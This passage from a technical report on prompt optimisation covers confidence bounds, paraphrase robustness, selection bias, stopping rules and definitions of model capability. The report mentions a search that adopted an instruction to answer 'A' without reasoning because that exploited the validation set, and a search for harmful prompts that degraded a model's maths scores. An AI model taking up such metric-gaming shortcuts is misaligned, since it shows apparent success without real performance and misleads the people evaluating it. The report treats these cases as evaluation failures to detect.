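The formulas use the true score, but the company only has the score on its test items. Suppose a prompt gets 19 out of 20 right, which is exactly 95%. A one-sided 95% lower bound is the lowest true score that would produce a result at least this good 5% of the time. It is the solution of

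s²⁰ + 20s¹⁹(1 − s) = 0.05

where the first term is the chance of getting all 20 right and the second is the chance of getting exactly 19. The answer is about 78%. At that score, unchecked answers would cost more than £2 per email, over four times the cost of checking them.

To show that a prompt's true score is above 95%, the company needs a test long enough that a prompt with a true score of exactly 95% would have at most a 5% chance of doing as well. If the prompt makes no mistakes, the test needs 59 items, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. With one mistake it needs 93, and with two it needs 124. A prompt that is above 95% can easily fail the 59-item test. One with a true score of 97% has about a 17% chance of getting every item right, and one at 99% has only about a 55% chance. To have an 80% chance of showing that the 97% prompt is above 95%, the company would need roughly 600 items.

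Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 tasks, since early changes tend to have large effects. That number is reasonable for telling a poor prompt from a much better one. But even a perfect score on 50 tasks can't show, at this level of confidence, that a prompt's true score is at least 95%.

The most common error bar makes small tests look more informative than they are. It is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 19 out of 20, that gives a range from 85% to an impossible 105%, and for 20 out of 20 the range has no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and found that these 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. They recommend either Wilson's interval, which works better near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian calculation. If every true score is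 equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian calculation for 19 out of 20 gives only a 28% probability that the true score is 95% or higher.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports Wilson intervals for a corrected version of CORE-Bench. Several systems scored 94.9% on its 39 tasks, with an interval from 83.1% to 98.6%. On a companion set of 19 tasks from mostly different fields, two systems got everything right, and the lower limit of their interval was still only 83.2%. Such reporting is unusual, and Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which gave any statistics.

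All these calculations assume that the items are independent and that nobody used them to choose the prompt. Fifty-nine emails from one supplier may test little more than one date format. If a search stops as soon as a validation score reaches 95%, that score will often be too high because of luck.

### Any wording or every wording

A claim that a model can do something usually covers more than one way of asking. In their July 2026 study of paraphrased questions, Faghih and colleagues counted a question as solved in three ways: if the model answered at least one wording correctly, if it answered the original wording correctly, and if it answered every wording correctly. They switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so differences came from the wording. These are some of the results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions:

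| Model | Any wording | Original wording | Every wording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3 8B | 51.0% | 28.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.5% | 65.2% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 87.6% | 81.8% | 69.8% |

GPT-4.1 could therefore pass or fail a 70% threshold depending on which column the tester used. Reasoning seems to narrow the gap in the two Qwen rows, but the researchers had usable results for only 275 questions with reasoning, compared with 388 without it. The paper's figures for mathematics are harder to use because its tables are inconsistent. GPT-4.1's every-wording score on GSM8K is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another.

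Faghih and colleagues treat the any-wording score as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows, arguing that a free-form answer is very unlikely to be right by chance. This argument is persuasive for a question about an obscure name or date, but less so when only a few answers are plausible. Users also can't get the higher score without knowing which wording produced the right answer. Judged by the most common verdict across the wordings, GPT-4.1 scored 75.1%, slightly below its score on the original questions.

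The every-wording score has the opposite problem, since it can only stay the same or fall as the tester adds wordings. It also magnifies grading errors. If a model answered all nine wordings of every question correctly and the grader wrongly rejected 2% of its answers at random, about 17% of the questions would count as failures. Faghih and colleagues reduced this risk by using four grading models and requiring at least three to agree.

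Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability as present when the average score over a range of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline τ and stays stable under small changes in wording. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.7% across the wordings, so it would meet the first condition if τ were 60%. Whether it meets the second depends on how much variation is acceptable. The definition doesn't set that limit or the value of τ.

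### Infeasible below ε, reliable above δ

A model may solve a problem on some attempts and not others, even when the wording stays the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose two cut-offs for p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. They call a problem infeasible for the model if p is below ε, reliably solvable if p is above δ, and in transition if p is between the two.

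They derive ε from 128 attempts. If all of them fail, the highest plausible success rate p at the 95% level solves (1 − p)¹²⁸ = 0.05, which gives about 3/128, or 2.3%. This is the same calculation as for 59 perfect answers, with failures in place of successes. They derive δ from a budget of eight attempts, setting it at 1/8, or 12.5%, so that the expected number of successes is at least one.

Eight attempts at p = 12.5% produce one success on average, but the chance that all eight fail is (7/8)⁸, or 34%. If "reliable" meant a 95% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, δ would have to be about 31%. Under the original rule, δ would be 6.25% for 16 attempts and 2% for 50. Since 2% is below ε, the same problem could count as both infeasible and reliably solvable. The model's behaviour determines p, but δ also depends on how many attempts someone will allow and how often they will accept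 having no success.

The cut-offs can also make steady progress look like a sudden new ability. Wang and colleagues consider a problem with five steps, all of which must be right. If the steps are independent, the chance of solving it is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the fifth power:

| Each step | All five steps | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | Infeasible |
| 40% | 1.0% | Infeasible |
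| 50% | 3.1% | In transition |
| 60% | 7.8% | In transition |
| 70% | 16.8% | Reliably solvable |

The model improves by the same ten points each time, but the overall success rate is the product of the steps' success rates, so it stays low at first and then climbs faster. The cut-offs turn that curve into a jump from "can't" to "can", and where the jump falls depends on δ. With δ at 3%, the problem becomes reliably solvable when each step is right half the time, but with δ at 50%, each step has to be right 87% of the time.

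A pass mark can have this effect even on a task with one step. Suppose a model's grades have a standard deviation of five points, and its average rises from 60 to 80 out of 100 in five-point stages. With a pass mark of 70, its pass rate rises from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and then 98%. With a pass mark of 90, the same improvement raises the pass rate only from almost 0% to 2%.

Wang and colleagues tested their account by training models only on single steps in unfamiliar systems of algebra, then giving them problems with two to five steps. Of the problems a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% rose above δ afterwards, with an average success rate of about 60%. The researchers call this a sharp phase transition, but comparing the model only before and after training can't show whether the success rate jumped or climbed steadily in between. The arithmetic also means that a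 prompt that slightly improves each step can carry a long task past a cut-off without supplying anything new.

### Are thresholds just conventions?

On one view, every threshold for saying that a model can do a task is a convention, and so is any claim of ability that depends on one. Nothing changes inside a model when its score goes from 94.9% to 95.1%, and the 95% confidence level is only a habit among statisticians. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model can do the task, because one requires 90% and the other 99%.

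This is a fair objection to a threshold chosen without a purpose, but a definite use limits the choice. The company chose 95% because a mistake cost £10 and a check cost 50p. With the same check, the threshold would be 75% if a mistake cost £2, and 99.9% if it cost £500. The company may have estimated these costs badly, but evidence could correct that error, as it couldn't if the threshold were only a convention.

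How to count attempts also depends on the use. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 98% of the time, but all three will succeed only 42% of the time. Anthropic recommends the first measure for tools where one success is enough and the second where users need consistent results. A δ of 12.5% can make sense for a programmer who generates eight solutions and keeps the one that passes the tests, but not for payment dates, because the company has no easy way to check which of eight dates is right.

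The confidence level can also depend on the consequences of being wrong. If the company can spot a bad prompt within a week and switch back, it can act on weaker evidence than 59 perfect answers. If mistakes would stay hidden for a year, it should require stronger evidence.

A general claim, such as that a model can do algebra, isn't tied to a single use that would set the threshold for success. A bare "can" or "can't" therefore hides the tester's choice of threshold, which readers might not agree with. Testers can give readers more information by publishing the success rate with its uncertainty, the number of attempts and the range of wordings, so that people with different uses can apply their own thresholds. Testers who want a single verdict should set the threshold before they see the scores, because afterwards it is easy to find one that the favoured prompt passes.

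## When to stop searching, and how much of a gain is selection

A prompt search needs a stopping rule as well as a threshold for how good the prompt has to be. Stopping too early misses better prompts, but searching for longer uses more compute and makes it more likely that a prompt will score highly by luck. The optimiser picks the prompt with the highest validation score, so that score tends to exceed the prompt's true score, an excess called selection bias.

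### Budgets, patience and targets

Most published searches run until they use up a fixed budget. Aali and colleagues allowed 16 trials for a random search over demonstrations and 13 for MIPROv2. Sadjoli and colleagues ran TextGrad for eight passes of three steps each, and kept a new instruction only if it beat the previous one on 100 validation items. Users can set GEPA's budget as a preset (light, medium or heavy), a number of full evaluations or a number of scored answers, according to DSPy's user guide *GEPA in depth*.

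A fixed budget makes the cost predictable but doesn't adjust to how the search is going. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025) reports that, for most methods, 10 rounds cost roughly twice as much as 5, and 15 rounds roughly three times as much. ProTeGi's cost rose faster because its feedback produced longer and longer prompts, yet its test scores sometimes levelled off or fell.

Other searches stop when the score stops improving. *MAPRO* (2025) ends a search when none of the last few rounds (three, for example) has raised the best validation score by more than a small tolerance. In *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering* (2025), searches that stopped after 5 or 10 steps without improvement ended within about 17 steps instead of 30, with slightly worse test scores. For prompts that label educational dialogue, *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) recommends stopping when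 two rewrites in a row each add less than 0.02 to kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

Stopping when the score stops improving can end a search too early, because a flat score may only mean that the last few proposals were poor. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) describes a search on spreadsheet tasks that raised the validation score from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11. A lucky score can also cause a false plateau. If a prompt with a true score of 70% happens to get 80%, a later prompt with a true score of 75% will usually fail to beat it.

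A search can also end when a prompt reaches a target score. GEPA's *stop conditions* documentation page gives 90% as an example. GEPA lets users combine a target with a limit on time, scored answers or rounds without improvement. A target suits a company that knows it needs 95% and wouldn't benefit from 98%. But the first score above the target is likely to be partly due to luck.

### Dropping weak prompts early

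An optimiser can save money by dropping some prompts before scoring them fully. GEPA discards a rewrite that does no better than its parent on three training items, which is a very small test. Suppose a rewrite is 10 points better because it corrects 15% of the answers and spoils 5%. On three random items, it beats its parent only 35% of the time. A rewrite that is no better, because it corrects 10% and spoils 10%, still passes 22% of the time. The odds are better in GEPA because the rewriting model has just read the failures on those same three items. For the same reason, passing the test shows little about how the rewrite will do on other items.

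Statisticians call the general problem best-arm identification, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each prompt is an arm with an unknown average score, and testing it on a random item is one pull. *Learning with a Budget* (2026) describes the two usual versions. With a fixed budget, the goal is to maximise the chance of finding the best arm in a set number of pulls. With a fixed confidence level, the method keeps pulling until the chance of having picked the best arm reaches that level. The second version can take thousands of items when the two leading prompts are almost equally good, although the choice between them then hardly matters.

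ProTeGi allocated its tests using a rule designed for a slightly different problem, in which a gambler wants to win as much as possible while learning which slot machine is best. Pryzant and colleagues point out that a prompt search only needs to find a good prompt by the end, and doesn't need good results along the way. They also considered Successive Rejects, which tests all the remaining prompts equally, drops the worst and repeats. With five prompts and 500 evaluations, the usual schedule tests all five on 56 items each, then brings the running total to 70 each for the best four, 93 for the best three and 139 for the last two. An equal split would have tested every prompt on 100 items, including those that were clearly poor.

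*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) finds that increasing the budget greatly improves the chance of picking a good prompt at first, but the benefit then tapers off. It recommends starting with a small budget and adding to it while the results keep improving. That advice applies to a fixed pool of prompts. A reflective search keeps writing new prompts, so it can still find a better one after running out of good candidates in the pool.

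Best-arm methods make the search more likely to pick the best prompt, but the winner's score is still biased upward because the search selects the prompt with the highest score.

### Fifty equally good prompts

Suppose an optimiser proposes fifty prompts that all have a true score of 70%, and scores each on 100 validation items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent across prompts, some scores would be well above 70% by chance, and the optimiser would keep the highest.

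The highest of K independent draws from a normal distribution is on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ depends only on K and is about 2.25 for fifty draws. With a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the winning prompt should therefore score about 70 + 2.25 × 4.6, or 80%. The apparent gain of 10 points comes entirely from selection, because the winning prompt is no better than the others.

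Real validation scores aren't independent, because every prompt faces the same items. Some questions are easy with almost any prompt, and a validation set with too many of them raises all fifty scores together. The score of prompt k is then

score(k) = 70% + c + u(k)

where c is the error that all the prompts share and u(k) is the error particular to prompt k. If the correlation between two prompts' scores is ρ, the shared error accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance and the particular error for the other 1 − ρ. The shared error can't affect which prompt wins, because it moves every score by the same amount. It also averages out to zero over many possible validation sets. That leaves

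expected excess = κ × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard error of a single score. At a correlation of 0.75, the square root is one half, and the excess falls from about 10 points to about 5. With such a correlation, two of these prompts would disagree on about 10 of the 100 items. If their answers were independent, they would disagree on 42.

| Prompts compared | Excess if independent | Excess at a correlation of 0.75 |
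|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 4.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 16 | 8.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 10.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 200 | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |

Trying 200 prompts instead of 50 adds only a point or two to the figures in the table, while using 400 validation items instead of 100 halves them all. A small validation set is therefore a bigger problem than a large search.

Prompts usually differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case, again separating errors shared across prompts from those particular to each prompt. Suppose the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and their particular errors have the same standard deviation, as they do when the correlation between prompts' errors is 0.75. The best of fifty prompts will then look about 7.3 points better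 than the average candidate, and half of that lead will be real.

### How large the bias is in practice

Hu and Tang measured the bias by running GEPA five times per setting on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and scoring the results on 600 items that the search never used. These are the average gains with 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scored answers:

| Task | Gain on validation items | Gain on new items |
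|---|---:|---:|
| Classifying questions (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. This bias affects anyone who takes the optimiser's own validation score as the result, but not the GEPA results described earlier, because Agrawal and colleagues reported scores on separate test sets.

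The bias was worse when there was little left to improve. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt, again with 16 validation items. The validation scores rose by 25 points on both classification tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

A larger validation set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but did not improve its prompts. With a budget of 1,000 scored answers, searches using 256 validation items could try only a tenth as many rewrites as those using 16. MIPROv2 chose from much the same pool of instructions with either set, and its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points with the larger one. The best size for a validation set therefore depends partly on whether the search would benefit more from using its budget to write more prompts.

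Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open models on maths and law questions. On average, the winning prompts scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference score, which is the expected score from choosing a prompt at random from a shortlist, with weights that barely favour the better ones. For example, a prompt that scored 40% would have a 52.5% chance of selection against one that scored 30%. Some of this gap is therefore not luck, because it includes any real lead the best prompt has over the others on the shortlist.

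### Stopping on a good score

Selection bias also arises when a search tests one prompt at a time and stops at the first good result. Suppose every prompt has a true score of 70%, and the search stops when a prompt gets at least 80 of 100 items right, which each prompt has a 1.6% chance of doing. If the scores are independent, the search has a 56% chance of reaching this target within fifty prompts, and the measured score will then be at least 10 points too high. With no limit on the number of prompts, the search would always reach the target.

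Many optimisers make a similar decision in every round, keeping a rewrite whenever its score goes up. Suppose a rewrite is truly 3 points worse than the current prompt, and the standard error of the measured difference is also 3 points. The rewrite will still look better about 16% of the time. In those cases, by Hu and Tang's formula, the measured change will be about 4.6 points too high on average, so a loss of 3 points will look like a gain of 1.6. In their searches with small models, only 4–39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so this error had many chances to occur.

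Checking a single comparison repeatedly has the same effect. If an experimenter runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of items, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

### Tests that allow for repeated checks

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that stays valid however often the search checks it. It works like a series of bets that the new prompt is better than the old one, starting with a stake of 1. The stake grows by half when only the new prompt gets an item right, falls by half when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the new prompt is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The search can check after every item and accept the new prompt as soon as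 the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

This guarantee applies to each decision separately, so a search that tests 100 useless rewrites may still accept up to five of them on average.

ZayxShawn tried the betting test on small Qwen models that answered partly at random, with no large improvement available. Keeping every rewrite that scored higher on 40 reused validation items led to 13–21 changes per search. On 120 fresh items, 72–100% of these changes did not help. The betting test accepted almost none of them. In another experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and the test accepted only its removal.

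Hu and Tang, by contrast, found that stricter acceptance rules did not improve complete searches. Requiring a rewrite to pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level reduced the real improvement on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points with two models. The difference probably comes from the size of the available gains. Removing ZayxShawn's harmful instruction raised accuracy by more than 50 points, which almost any test would detect. When the improvements are smaller and the validation set has only a few dozen items, a strict test rejects most of them. It may be better to let the search accept some mistakes and then check the final prompt properly.

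Yin and colleagues use a similar bet to decide when to end the whole search. Their bet pays off when new proposals fail to improve the validation score by at least one point on average. If the old and new prompts do equally well on all 200 validation items, the largest bet they allow multiplies the stake by 2.7 per round, so the stake takes about four such rounds to reach 20. The procedure starts a new bet every round so that early improvements don't hide a later stall. When the search ends, the procedure returns the prompt from just before the stall seems to have begun.

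On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, this rule stopped the search after 4 rounds instead of 40 and used 91.6% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The test score was 82.4%, compared with 82.0% for the full search. On a set of office documents, the score was 32.6% with the rule and 33.7% with the full search, but with only 172 test items, the true effect of stopping early could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 6. The rule did not stop the spreadsheet search, which was still improving.

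In a search on maths questions, stopping early also avoided a bad prompt. At round 16, the full search accepted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, because "A" was the right answer unusually often. The stopping rule had ended the search at round 8 because the proposals were no longer helping, not because it had detected the trick.

The rule can still stop a productive search. While proposals remain worthwhile, it guarantees an average of at least 20 rounds before a false alarm, but some of the searches had a budget of 40. It also evaluates new proposals on items that were used in choosing the current prompt. If that prompt scored well on those items by luck, good proposals will look worse than they are.

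*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers when to stop scoring a model on a task, not when to stop searching for a better prompt. Its software stops when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough, for example less than 5 points wide. This saves evaluations but doesn't show whether a better prompt exists.

### Reusing the test set

Selection bias returns if a team uses its test set more than once, because the team is then using it to choose a prompt, which makes it a validation set. Suppose the team scores its final prompt on 1,000 test items, doesn't like the result, changes the optimiser's settings and searches again. After five searches, it reports the best test score. If all five prompts have a true score of 70% and their luck is independent, the reported score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. This is much less than the 10 points in the earlier example because there are more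 items and fewer prompts.

New test items are the simplest solution, but they can be expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a reusable holdout, a set of items that a team can consult only through a program that limits how much the team learns. In one version, the program compares a prompt's score on the working items with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the working score, which the team already had. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The team finds out that its prompt fits the working items too closely, but learns little about the holdout items.

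According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses that a reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size. The reusable holdout also adds noise to hide the individual items. In prompt optimisation, the holdout may have a few hundred items and the gain may be a few points, so the noise could easily hide the gain as well.

### Checking the winner

The most important check is to score the chosen prompt on items the search never used. Even a small set helps. In searches with 16 validation items, Hu and Tang scored the starting and final prompts on 64 new items, which removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large for judging most gains, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

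The original prompt should face the same test items, because the comparison then cancels the error that the two prompts share. Suppose the original gets 70 of 100 items right and the optimised prompt gets 76. The new prompt gained 10 items and lost 4, and the other 86 came out the same. If neither prompt were better, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, is

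p = 2 × (1001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.18

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 heads in 14 tosses. This is the exact McNemar test. Two equally good prompts would differ by this much almost one time in five, so the 6-point gain is weak evidence of a real improvement. A split of 12 to 2 would have given p = 0.01. With 500 items and the same proportions, 50 gained and 20 lost, p would be below 0.001.

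The test assumes that the experimenter chose the prompt without using these items. In the suppliers' email example, the rewritten prompt gained 13 validation emails and lost 2, which gives p = 0.007. That is strong evidence if it was the only rewrite, but if it was the best of twenty, the experimenter should allow for twenty chances to get a result like this. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies p by the number of comparisons and gives 0.15 here.

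Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method are less strict corrections. Holm's multiplies the smallest p by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Benjamini–Hochberg, which Aali and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Prompts scored on the same items have correlated scores, so an experimenter can also resample the items to estimate how large a gain the best of many prompts would show by luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) found that the best of 36 prompts raised the weakest group's score by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected from chance alone.

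A large test set can show that one prompt is better than another, but not that the optimiser would find an equally good prompt next time, because the search depends on random choices such as which items the proposer reads. Sadjoli and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat their searches. Suppose five searches with different random seeds produce test gains of 7, 1, 4, −1 and 6 points. The average is 3.4, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 7.6. Reporting only the best search would give a gain of 7 points, while reporting only the fourth would suggest that the method did harm.

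A prompt's effect can also vary between deployments. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that improved the classification of users' requests by 4.6 points in one deployment, reduced it by 3.4 in a second and had no effect in a third. Repeating a search in the first deployment would not have revealed these differences.

The part of a gain that passes these checks is the average improvement over the original prompt on new items and across repeated searches, provided it is too large to attribute to chance. In Hu and Tang's GEPA searches with 16 validation items, about half of the apparent gain on TREC passed. On Banking77, the remaining 1.2 points had a standard error of 1.7, so there may have been no real gain.

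A gain that survives these checks isn't necessarily evidence of ability. The instruction to answer "A" would also do well on an untouched test set if "A" was the right answer just as often there. In the suppliers' emails, the line about putting the day first supplied a fact, while the reminder to count may have brought out an ability. Both could produce gains that hold up on new emails, so the checks can't be used to distinguish between them.

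## What it means for a model to have a capability

Deciding whether a prompt revealed an ability or supplied one requires a definition of ability that still applies when a model passes a task with one prompt and fails it with another.

### Competence and performance

Students can fail an exam because they are nervous or pass it by cheating, so their results don't always reflect what they know. Cognitive scientists therefore separate competence from performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms so that they also apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers often question whether a model's success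 shows competence, but rarely whether its failure shows a lack of it.

A competent model can fail a test because the test demands an extra skill. To find out whether models follow English grammar, Hu and Frank asked them which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. This often gave better results, because a model can use the right verb without being able to judge sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating such probabilities as the model's competence and its prompted answers as its performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from a test of whether a model can track a character's false beliefs. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a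 higher probability to the right continuation. Probabilities are less helpful for a long calculation, where the right answer may become likely only after the model has written out the steps.

Too little computation can also hide competence. An experimental model called Huginn can process a sentence many times before it writes anything. One test sentence described putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and needing larger jars because the missing word was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few passes, but "glow sticks" after more. Interference between two mechanisms inside a network can hide competence too. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2, had formed a general method, but memorised answers lowered their scores on new sums until further training removed the memorisation.

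Comparisons with people can mislead for similar reasons. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the questions. This prompt had understated the models' capability, because with a few examples added they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

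A single wrong answer is even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues point out that it may come from ambiguous wording, unstable output or a grader that misread the reply, so they define capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar items.

### Some prompt that works

If one failure doesn't show inability, it seems natural to require success under some conditions rather than all of them. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call this the orthodox analysis and suggest that people who build and test models generally work with it:

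A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the task's questions.

The conditions include the prompt and the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities. The same conditions have to work for all the questions, so this definition is stricter than the any-wording score in Faghih and colleagues' study, which allowed a different successful wording for each question.

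Prompt optimisation is a search for what logicians call a witness, an example that proves a claim of this kind. If the search finds a prompt with a high enough true score, the model can do the task on this definition. A failed search doesn't prove that the model can't, because a better prompt may still exist.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses a weaker definition, under which a model is capable of answering a question if a right answer is among the responses it can produce. Harding and Sharadin's example of a program that picks every word at random shows why such a definition needs a minimum probability. If the program chooses among 100,000 pieces of text, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of answering "57" to any question, and would almost certainly do so at least once in a million attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* excludes this program by requiring the chance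 of success to exceed a cut-off, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

Reliability isn't always enough to show a capability, however. In another of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a model is told to output 57 whatever the user asks, and is then asked for 23 + 34. It answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers.

Used as a fixed prompt, this isn't a witness for addition. Only 38 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 57, so the prompt would score less than 0.5%. But Harding and Sharadin count any rule for turning questions into inputs as a prompting strategy, including one that works out each total and inserts it in place of 57. That strategy would score 100%, and on the orthodox analysis the model would then be able to add. A fixed prompt could get the same result by listing all 8,100 answers. The next section covers a theorem showing that, for some networks,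 a suitable prompt exists for practically any task.

### Counting only the attempts

Philosophers have long had a similar problem with human abilities. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023) gives the example of a five-year-old who throws darts wildly. She might hit the bullseye, but few people would say she is able to. Requiring the action to be likely doesn't help, because a professor in the middle of a lecture is able to take off her shoes and leave, though she almost certainly won't. Ability seems to depend on whether the person would succeed if they tried. This view is called the conditional analysis of ability, and it goes back to David Hume.

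Harding and Sharadin adapt it to models. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model can fail under some conditions at a task it can do, so ability requires success only under some set of conditions.
2. One success may be luck, so the model has to succeed reliably under those conditions.
3. Even reliable success can be a side effect of doing something else, such as repeating a number from the prompt. Only outputs directed at the task should count.
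4. An output is directed at the task if this explains the output better than any rival explanation does.

They conclude that a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of conditions, its output is reliably correct when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They say that the model "tries" when its output is best explained this way, without implying that it has intentions.

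They make the fourth premise testable by using the fact that a good explanation predicts what would happen if things were different. Their behavioural test requires, first, that the output change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, such as from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, and second, that it stay the same when only the wording changes, for instance to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model told to output 57 fails the first part. If the prompt asks instead for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to answer 57, it fails the second. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) similarly describes competence with word meanings as performance that depends only on the properties relevant to the task.

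An attempt can also be wrong. A model that answers 56 to both wordings of 23 + 34, and 57 to 24 + 34, is responding to the sum, but its answers are one too low.

The tester discards outputs that aren't attempts and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose a cautious chatbot declines 60 of 100 medical questions and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly. Its score is 36%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. If outputs that aren't attempts never earn a mark,

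score = share of questions attempted × success rate among attempts

so a new prompt can raise the score through either factor. Harding and Sharadin suggest that demonstrations help partly by making the model attempt the right task, while a request for step-by-step reasoning improves its success when it does. If demonstrations led the chatbot to attempt 80 questions at the same success rate, its score would double to 72%.

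The same distinction helps explain why GPT-5 mini's AIME score fell sharply when GEPA searched for harmful prompts. Replies that ended with the words "final answer" instead of a number would have ended that way for any problem, so they weren't attempts at an answer by the behavioural test.

The success rate means little if a model makes very few attempts. If it attempts one question in 100 and gets that one right, the rate is 100%. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases. They also consider a model so thoroughly trained to refuse harmful tasks that no prompt could make it attempt one. Perhaps the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to say it is able to do the task.

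Mandelkern describes a repaired account, in which a person can do something if trying some action available to them would result in their doing that thing. For example, a darts player who unknowingly sees everything mirror-reversed can hit the left side of the board by aiming at the right. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability of outputs that count as performing it. The model that always refuses would then lack the ability, because nothing it is likely to write would lead to the harmful output.

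### A method and a list of answers

Suppose that two searches produce prompts for two-digit addition. The first prompt gives a method, which is to add the units, carry a ten if they come to 10 or more, and then add the tens. The second lists 500 sums with their totals, and the model copies the total of the closest match. The table shows what happens when the tester changes the input:

| Change | Prompt with the method | Prompt with the list |
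|---|---:|---:|
| None: "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 | 57 |
| "What is 24 + 34?" | 58 | 57 |
| "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" | 57 | 57 |
| List gives 61 as the total of 23 + 34 | Not applicable | 61 |

The output under the first prompt passes both parts of the test. Under the second prompt, the output stays at 57 when the sum changes, so it fails the first part. The last row tests whether the model is adding or copying. If it were adding, a false entry in the list should make no difference, but it copies the false total.

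A test on new items would also reveal copying from this list, which covers only 6% of the possible sums. Copying from a list of all 8,100 is harder to detect, because the prompt would contain the right answer to whichever two-digit sum the tester chose, though the false entry would still reveal it.

Whether a model with the full list can add depends partly on what the claim covers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a system that relies on a giant table of sums isn't competent at addition, because it can't handle new cases. Harding and Sharadin are more willing to accept memorisation when the range of questions is fixed. Someone who has memorised which of an auction house's vases are forgeries can pick out the forgeries there, though he couldn't recognise an unfamiliar one. The list may be enough for a program that only receives two-digit sums, but it isn't enough for addition in general, because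 the program would fail on a three-digit number.

The prompt that gives the method raises a different problem. With that prompt, the model passes the behavioural test even if it didn't know how to carry until it read the prompt. The test can separate adding from copying, but it can't show whether the method came from the weights or the prompt. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model can add in either case because the prompt is one of the conditions, so what this report calls new competence counts as an ability of the model.

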